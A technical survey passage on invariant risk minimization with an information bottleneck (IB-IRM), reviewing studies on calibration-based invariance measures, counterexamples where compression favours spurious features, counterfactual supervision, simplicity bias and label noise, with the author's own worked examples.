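
Accuracy measures invariance only indirectly, because a classifier can be accurate in a test environment even when its outputs mean something different there. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, propose a measure based on calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident on each of 100 images, it gets about 80 of them right.

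Their main measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into M bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m and N the total. Invariance does not require a low ECE. A model whose confidence is 0.1 too high in every environment is badly calibrated, but its outputs have the same meaning everywhere. Yoshida and Naganuma therefore look at how much the ECE varies between environments, and treat a small variance as a sign of invariance.

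In a comparison of IRMv1, IB-IRM and several other approximations of IRM, IB-IRM had the smallest variance in expected calibration error (ECE). This is the most favourable result for IB-IRM from outside the original paper. The study presents it as evidence that compression can help a model become invariant. On coloured digits the methods differed less, since IRMv1, Bayesian IRM and the Pareto method also had similar calibration in the training and test environments.

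However, equal calibration errors do not establish invariance. For example, a model for AC-CMNIST that uses only colour has accuracies of 80%, 90% and 10% in the three environments. If it is always 85% confident, its calibration errors are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.75, and the gap shows that it is not invariant. If it makes the same predictions with 51% confidence, the errors are 0.29, 0.39 and 0.41, so their variance almost disappears even though the model still uses only colour.

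Yoshida and Naganuma exclude such cases by assuming that models are overconfident, which is usually true of modern networks. They also report that models with consistent calibration were mostly well calibrated in their experiments. But a variance penalty on the representation tends to make a network less confident, so the assumption is least likely to hold for IB-IRM. In the extreme case, a collapsed model that gives both classes a 50% probability has a calibration error near zero in every environment with balanced classes. The measure is therefore informative only alongside accuracy, and Yoshida and Naganuma say that no approximation of IRM is generally more accurate than a well-tuned ERM.

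They also plot IRMv1's accuracy on coloured digits during training. As test accuracy rises, training accuracy falls, and the two curves are roughly mirror images around 50%. Some loss in training accuracy is unavoidable on this dataset, because switching from colour to shape lowers it from about 85% to 75%. But a model that made this switch would also reach 75% at test. The mirror-image curves suggest that the network is mostly relying less on colour without learning much about shape.

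### Comparisons with ERM and newer methods

The available evidence does not show that IB-IRM generally outperforms ERM. It clearly beats ERM in some of the original experiments, such as CS-CMNIST, but Li and Xie found that it matched ERM on one dataset and did worse on the other. IB-ERM does better than IB-IRM on photographs and shows small gains on real time series, which weakens the argument for combining the information bottleneck and IRM terms.

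Newer methods usually do better than IB-IRM in direct comparisons. FMI outperformed IB-IRM on both of Li and Xie's image datasets, and IIB and CE-IRM had higher accuracy on CS-CMNIST. Each comparison comes from the newer method's developers, who had more reason to tune their own method well than to tune IB-IRM.

Many recent comparisons leave out IB-IRM. Yoshida and Slavakis, for example, describe it but test only ERM, IRMv1, Bayesian IRM and a method called BLO, with and without their new penalties. Averaged over their four datasets, the IRM variants score about 20 points higher than ERM, but almost all of that gain comes from the two datasets with artificial colours. On coloured digits, ERM scores 30.9% and IRMv1 64.7%, and on coloured pictures of clothing, they score 28.4% and 74.3%. On PACS, ERM has the highest score, 76.7%, and on VLCS, a benchmark of ordinary photographs from four sources,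 the best method beats ERM by 1.3 points.

Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, address the tuning of λ by having a second network set the penalty weight during training. This network is trained to maximise the penalty, while the main network is trained to minimise the total loss. On celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise smiles and gender is the spurious feature, their best version reaches an average accuracy of 79.5%, against 76.3% for IRM. They test on seven datasets, including satellite data, incomes and house prices. Their tables include neither IB-IRM nor ERM, so they show an improvement over IRM but not whether either method is better than ordinary training.

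## When does compression keep the spurious feature and discard the useful one?

Theorem 4 assumes that the spurious features are a noisy function of the invariant ones, so any score that uses the spurious features is more variable. Deng and Jia drop this assumption and construct examples in which the spurious feature varies less than the invariant one.

### A spurious feature with fewer values

Their second counterexample has one invariant and one spurious feature. The invariant feature is −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the label is 1 when this feature is positive and 0 otherwise. The spurious feature is +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 0 in the first training environment, and +0.5 and −0.5 in the second. In the test environment, the signs are reversed.

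| Score | Entropy in training (bits) | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 2.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Spurious feature | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Both features classify the training data perfectly, so both satisfy the risk limit and the invariance constraint. Any accurate linear mix of the two still takes six values and has 2.58 bits of entropy. Because IB-IRM minimizes entropy, it selects the spurious feature alone and misclassifies every test example. ERM and IRM allow both this classifier and the correct one.

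The invariant feature determines the label here, so the problem is FIIF even though the label causes the spurious feature. The example depends on the model being linear, because a nonlinear feature extractor could output only the sign of the invariant feature, which has 1 bit, and compression would then favor neither feature.

Replacing entropy with variance also changes the outcome. With the worst-case margin held at 1, the variance averaged over the two environments is 2.42 for the invariant feature alone and 2.50 for the spurious feature alone. The mix 0.3 · Z_inv + 0.8 · Z_spu has the lowest variance, 2.35, but it misclassifies the test examples with an invariant value of ±2, which make up a third of the test set. The variance penalty is less harmful than the entropy limit in this case, but it still leads to a classifier that uses the spurious feature.

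The first counterexample is less convincing, because each training environment contains only one class. The invariant feature equals the spurious one plus noise of ±1. The spurious feature is always −2 in one training environment and always 2 in the other, so every label is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The spurious feature has no entropy within either environment, and IB-IRM selects it. At test time it is always 1 while the labels vary, which gives an error of 50%. But most methods would also fail on a training set with only camels in one country and only cows in the other.

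### Spurious features that separate the labels

Theorem 2 of Deng and Jia generalises the examples. It assumes that the invariant features are bounded and strictly separable in training and have support overlap. It then adds two conditions:

- a linear classifier on the spurious features alone can separate the two classes in the pooled training data;
- H(Z_inv) > H(Z_spu) in every training environment.

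According to the theorem, ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail under these conditions for any risk threshold. In the proof, the separating classifier makes no training errors, so it is optimal in every environment and satisfies the invariance constraint. The second condition is supposed to give it the lower entropy.

That last step isn't quite right, because the condition compares the entropies of whole feature vectors, while IB-IRM compares those of representations or scores. Suppose two invariant features take the values (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) or (0, −1) with equal probability, and the label is 1 if their sum is positive. Together they have 2 bits of entropy, but their sum takes only two values and has 1 bit. Let a single spurious feature be −1 for class 0 and either 1 or 2, with equal probability, for class 1, which gives it 1.5 bits. Both conditions of the theorem hold, yet the accurate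 score with the lowest entropy is the sum of the invariant features. The theorem needs a condition on the lowest-entropy accurate score that each kind of feature allows.

Deng and Jia argue that the first condition is easy to meet in high dimensions. If the spurious features have one fixed value per class in each environment, n environments produce 2n points. For dimensions from 100 to 10,000, they drew as many random points as there were dimensions and labelled them at random. A linear classifier separated the points in all 100 runs. This follows from linear algebra, since that many random points are linearly independent and a linear function can take any chosen values on them. They conclude that the spurious features are probably separable if there are fewer environments than half the number of spurious dimensions.

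This seems too pessimistic for photographs. Backgrounds differ between images, so the number of points is closer to the number of images than to twice the number of environments. A few cows on sand can then prevent separation, unless the model has enough features to fit those images individually.

### Asking a labeller

If the training data cannot distinguish the two kinds of feature, some other information has to. Deng and Jia propose counterfactual supervision, which means changing the extracted features of an example artificially and asking someone what the label would then be. Their method, CSIB, works as follows:

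1. Train IB-ERM, which extracts features with low entropy that predict the label.
2. Split the input into the directions that the feature extractor uses and the directions that it ignores.
3. Take one training example and make two altered copies. Set the directions in use to a large negative value in one and a large positive value in the other, and leave the rest as it was.
4. Ask a labeller whether the two copies have the same label.
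5. If they do, the extracted features have no effect on the label. Remove those directions from the data and return to step 1. If the labels differ, keep the classifier.

In the second counterexample, the first round extracts the spurious feature. For an example with an invariant value of 3, the altered copies have spurious values of −100 and 100. Their invariant value is still 3, so both belong to class 1, and the method removes the spurious feature. The next round extracts the invariant feature. Changing it to −100 and 100 changes the label, so the method stops.

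CSIB does not compare environments, so it can work with only one. Assuming their weaker condition instead of support overlap, Deng and Jia prove that it succeeds for all three kinds of dependence they consider, including the one in Theorem 4. For the case where the invariant features equal the spurious ones plus noise, Deng and Jia also assume that the spurious features separate the labels.

The proof assumes that the matrix S that mixes the features is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), but the theorem omits this restriction and the model allows any invertible matrix. Suppose the learner observes X₁ = Z_inv + Z_spu and X₂ = Z_spu, and the first round extracts X₂. Changing X₂ while holding X₁ fixed also changes Z_inv, since Z_inv = X₁ − X₂. The labeller then correctly reports two different labels, so the method keeps the spurious feature.

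Labelling takes only one comparison per round, but producing an example that a person can judge is harder. Changing the background of a photograph while keeping the animal requires a way to separate the two, which is much of the original problem. Setting a direction in pixel space to an extreme value might produce an image that shows neither a cow nor a camel. Deng and Jia list the extra supervision and the restriction to linear models as limitations.

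### Experiments where IB-ERM does worse than ERM

Deng and Jia test the methods on three synthetic problems, each with five invariant and five spurious features. The first is the unit test with cows and camels, changed so that the background always matches the animal in training. The second builds the invariant features by adding noise to the spurious ones. In the third, the label determines the spurious features. In both the second and third problems, the spurious features have less entropy than the invariant ones. The table gives test errors with three training environments and ten hyperparameter settings per method.

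| Problem | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant features have less entropy | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Invariant features are spurious ones plus noise | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Label determines spurious features | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

On the last two problems, adding the variance penalty raises ERM's error to chance level and IRM's from near zero to at least 0.33. This is direct evidence that compression can make a working method fail. IRM's success without the penalty is consistent with Theorem 2, which shows only that IRM allows bad solutions. The result also depends on tuning, since IRM had an error of 0.50 on the second problem when three settings were tried instead of ten. All methods chose their settings using 20 labelled test examples, which they would not have in practice.

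A further experiment weakens some of the earlier evidence for the entropy term. Deng and Jia restored the original unit test, in which the background does not always match the animal. With a single linear classifier, ERM had an error of 0.45 and IB-ERM had an error of 0.00, much as Ahuja and colleagues found. With a linear layer before the classifier, both had an error of 0.00. The extra layer does not let the model represent any new functions, so it must have changed how the model trains. This supports the explanation that ERM fails on that test because it learns the small animal features too slowly, and it means that ERM can succeed there without the entropy term.

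On coloured digits made with the AC-CMNIST recipe, ERM and IB-ERM both scored 9.9%, IRM 20.4%, IB-IRM 43.8% and CSIB 60.0%. IB-IRM's average is below the 50% expected from guessing, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. CSIB is above chance but well short of the 75% achievable from shape alone. Colour mismatches the label in 10% or 20% of training images, so it doesn't separate the labels and Theorem 2 doesn't apply. The comparison shows that extra labels help on a PIIF problem, which is separate from the counterexamples.

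### Are shortcuts simpler than the intended feature?

A more general objection is that spurious features are often simpler than the features people want a model to use. The colour of the ground seems simpler than the shape of a cow, so a preference for simplicity may favour the ground. But "simple" can mean that a representation contains few bits or that the rule for computing it is easy to learn.

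Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, study the second kind. They use the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest total description of the model and the training labels:

L(p) + N · (average bits per label under p)

L(p) is the length of the description of model p, and N is the number of examples. Suppose L(p) is 2,000 bits greater for a rule based on shape than for one based on colour, but the shape rule saves 0.2 bits per label. The total length of the model and labels is then shorter with the colour rule until N reaches 10,000, and shorter with the shape rule beyond that. More varied environments make colour a worse predictor, so the switch to shape takes fewer examples.

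More data can also do harm. Some spurious rules are more complicated than the invariant rule but more accurate in training. As N grows, the total saving from encoding the labels more accurately eventually exceeds the extra length of the spurious rule's description, and the learner switches from the invariant rule to the spurious one. There can therefore be a middle range of dataset sizes in which a preference for simplicity protects against both kinds of spurious feature.

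Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a colour and a watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns. They estimated L(p) from the extra loss a network incurs before it has learned the rule, so a simple rule is one learned from few examples. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features agreed well with the predictions (correlation 0.976). Networks used colour before shape in one setting, and shape before the watermark in the other.

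These results support the claim that networks learn shortcuts first, but they don't test an entropy limit. A network may need many examples to learn which watermarks go with which label. Once it has learned them, it can output only the implied label, which takes 1 bit. A network that classifies by shape can also output 1 bit, so an entropy limit on the output constrains both equally, however much harder one rule was to learn. The limit therefore doesn't protect against complicated spurious rules in the way Marty and colleagues describe.

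For the same reason, it does not automatically favour a simple shortcut in a flexible network. The danger may be greater early in training, when the network has a clean signal from colour but only a variable, partly learned one from shape. A variance penalty could then suppress the shape signal before it becomes useful. None of these experiments tests that possibility directly.

### Compression with too few environments

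Another version of the objection concerns information that the training data do not show to be useful. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, identify two necessary conditions for a classifier to be optimal in every environment. It must be optimal in all training environments, and its representation must keep the invariant information in the input:

I(Φ(X); Φ_inv(X)) = I(X; Φ_inv(X))

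where Φ_inv is a representation that depends only on the invariant features and predicts the label as well as they do. If Φ has lost this information, no classifier on top of it can recover it.

Suppose both grass and a cow's shape predict the label perfectly in training. A representation with only the grass then satisfies the first condition and violates the second. Vuong and colleagues apply this to the most compressed representation that is still optimal in training. They state that it loses invariant information unless one of three conditions holds:

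- the representation is already invariant;
- the training environments cover every combination of invariant and spurious features;
- the classifier remains optimal under every change to the input that leaves the invariant features alone.

From this they conclude that a bottleneck helps only with a sufficient and diverse set of training environments. This conclusion is stronger than their result supports. If the environments cover every combination, joint support overlap holds and ERM already succeeds in the linear problems above, so their conclusion would limit the bottleneck's benefit to cases where it isn't needed. Theorem 4 describes a different case, in which the spurious features take new values at test time and minimising the entropy produces an invariant representation. The first of the three conditions covers this case, but it assumes the outcome that the bottleneck is supposed to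 produce.

Their equation can also be too strict, because a representation only needs to keep the information that affects the label. In the second counterexample, suppose Φ_inv outputs the exact invariant value, which carries 2.58 bits. A representation that keeps only the sign of this value violates the equation, even though the sign determines every label in every environment.

Vuong and colleagues still illustrate a real risk in their experiments. They trained networks on three of the four image styles in PACS, tested them on the fourth, and varied the weight of the bottleneck penalty.

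| Test style | Accuracy at weight 1 (%) | At weight 10 | At weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.7 | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| Paintings | 89.8 | 87.9 | 85.6 |
| Cartoons | 82.4 | 82.2 | 75.9 |
| Sketches | 82.6 | 78.5 | 44.1 |

Accuracy on sketches falls by 38 points while accuracy on photographs hardly changes. A very large penalty can collapse any representation, but that would not explain this difference. Photographs, paintings and cartoons contain colour and texture as well as outlines, while sketches contain little besides outlines. The penalty seems to have led the network to discard information about outlines that it did not need for the training images. This interpretation is plausible, but it is based on one dataset, and the comparison does not include a penalty weight of zero.

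Vuong and colleagues report an average of 62.6% for IB-IRM and 63.3% for ERM across five benchmarks. IB-IRM scores higher on three of the five, but its largest shortfall is on DomainNet, where it scores 35.1% against ERM's 40.9%. They also combined IRM and IB-IRM with SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training. SWAD alone scored 66.9%, SWAD with IRM 65.4% and SWAD with IB-IRM 65.1%. Since adding IRM already lowers the score by 1.5 of the 1.8 points, compression can account for little of the drop.

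### Learning many features first

Vuong and colleagues recommend ensembles, because several differently trained models together are more likely to retain the invariant information than one model is. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) similarly propose giving the network a wide range of potentially useful features before applying an invariance method. They note that penalties are often either too strong to optimise reliably or too weak to have the desired effect.

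The Bonsai algorithm has two kinds of training episode. In a discovery episode, the training objective and data prevent the network from using the features it found earlier, so it has to find others. For example, a network that first learned a digit's colour might now learn its shape. In a synthesis episode, a single network learns to reproduce all the features found so far. The invariance method then starts from this network.

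*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) supports this order by arguing that training with an invariance objective is unlikely to improve features that the network learned poorly beforehand. A penalty can then reduce the use of colour, but the network has no good shape feature to use instead. The paper also criticises Bonsai and weight averaging as unstable and computationally intensive. They need several rounds of training from different starting points, and they can lose useful features because intermediate ones are hard to judge.

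Marty and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that pretraining on diverse data could have a similar effect. If a network already has most of what it needs to recognise an animal's shape, a rule based on shape takes fewer additional bits to describe.

Learning many features is compatible with an entropy limit if the limit is applied afterwards. A network can learn both colour and shape, and the limit can then remove colour. Some experiments with IB-IRM do a weak form of this by delaying the variance penalty. But a larger set of features also contains more spurious ones, so some combination of them is more likely to separate the training labels. Learning many features first therefore keeps the limit from excluding a useful feature before the network has learned it, but it does not reduce the problem in Theorem 2 and may make it worse.

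### Noisy labels reduce the value of useful features

Label noise is another problem, because a bottleneck rewards information about the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied this without environments or an invariance term. It compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained using the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which adds noise to the representation and penalises an upper bound on I(X;Z), as IIB does.

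When 50% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were corrupted evenly across classes, the ordinary network scored 79.4% and VIB scored 10.0%, which is chance for ten classes. With 40% corruption that favoured particular wrong classes, the ordinary network scored 77.8% and VIB 73.8%. On a graph of scientific papers with 40% noise, accuracy with a graph bottleneck fell from 69.5% to 55.1% between epochs 20 and 100, presumably because the model was fitting more of the wrong labels.

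Compression can discard the useful feature when labels are noisy, partly because noise reduces the label information gained per bit stored. With ten equally common classes and correct labels, knowing the class gives 3.32 bits of information about the label. If half the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, it gives only 0.74 bits. The representation still needs 3.32 bits to record the class, so each stored bit gives 0.22 bits of label information instead of 1. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.01, at which recording the class still adds a penalty of only 0.03 for a gain of 0.74. The collapse at 50% noise therefore probably came from the difficulty of training, not from the objective's best solution.

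Label noise matters more when the spurious feature follows the recorded label. In AC-CMNIST, colour and shape have the same entropy, but colour is more informative about the training labels, so a bottleneck objective without an invariance term favours colour over shape at every β.

Huang and colleagues respond with two encoders, one for information about the clean labels and one for information about the errors. Their method, LaT-IB, first trains the clean encoder on all the data. It then sorts the examples as probably clean, probably mislabelled or uncertain, and trains the two encoders to differ. On the noisiest version of a CIFAR-10 set with human labelling errors, it scores 88.0%, compared with 73.8% for VIB. VIB reaches 91.2% when another method corrects the labels first, so compression works much better once the noise has been dealt with.

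### When invariance removes the shortcut first

The objections so far mostly concern compression by itself. In IB-IRM, the risk limit and the invariance constraint are supposed to exclude low-entropy spurious features before minimizing entropy selects among the rest. A small change to Deng and Jia's second counterexample shows how this can work.

Suppose the spurious feature is ±1 in both training environments, but now has the wrong sign for 10% of examples in the first and 20% in the second, independently of the invariant value. It still has 1 bit of entropy, compared with 2.58 bits for the invariant feature. But it no longer classifies the training data perfectly, so a risk threshold of zero excludes it. Under the cross-entropy loss, the invariance constraint also excludes it, because the label probabilities given the spurious feature differ between environments.

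Every remaining linear score must include the invariant feature. Including any amount of the spurious feature as well now adds independent noise within each class, which raises the entropy. IB-IRM therefore selects the invariant feature alone, even though it has more than twice the entropy of the spurious one.

The exact constraints exclude the spurious feature no matter how rarely it is wrong, but the weighted loss used in training can favor it. With cross-entropy measured in bits and no invariance penalty, a linear model that uses only the spurious feature has a lower loss than one that uses the invariant feature when the weight ν on the entropy exceeds about 0.38. If the spurious feature is wrong in only 1% and 2% of cases in the two training environments, a weight of 0.07 is enough.

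An invariance penalty can prevent this, but its strength depends on how much the environments differ. IIB's penalty, I(Y;E|Z), shows by how much:

| Error of the spurious feature in the two environments | Penalty on the spurious feature (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 0.001 |
| 10% and 20% | 0.014 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.53 |

The spurious feature is easy to detect when its correlation with the label reverses between environments, but if the correlation differs by only a few percentage points, λ must be very large. In the original counterexample, the spurious feature always predicts the label correctly, so this penalty is zero and no value of λ helps.

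Which constraint excludes a spurious feature depends on how informative the invariant features are about the label. When they are fully informative (FIIF), a tight risk limit can exclude a spurious feature that makes additional mistakes. When they are only partially informative (PIIF), a risk limit loose enough to allow the invariant rule may also allow a more accurate spurious one, and then only the invariance constraint can exclude it.

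The condition for IB-IRM to find the invariant features follows from this. Let 𝒜 be the set of scores that meet both the risk limit and the invariance constraint. IB-IRM relies only on the invariant features if

min H(score using only Z_inv) < H(any score using Z_spu)

where both sides include only scores in 𝒜, and the entropies are summed over the training environments. The entropy of a feature that the constraints have already excluded does not matter. In the original counterexample, the 1-bit spurious feature is in 𝒜 and wins. In the modified one it is not, and the 2.58-bit invariant feature wins.
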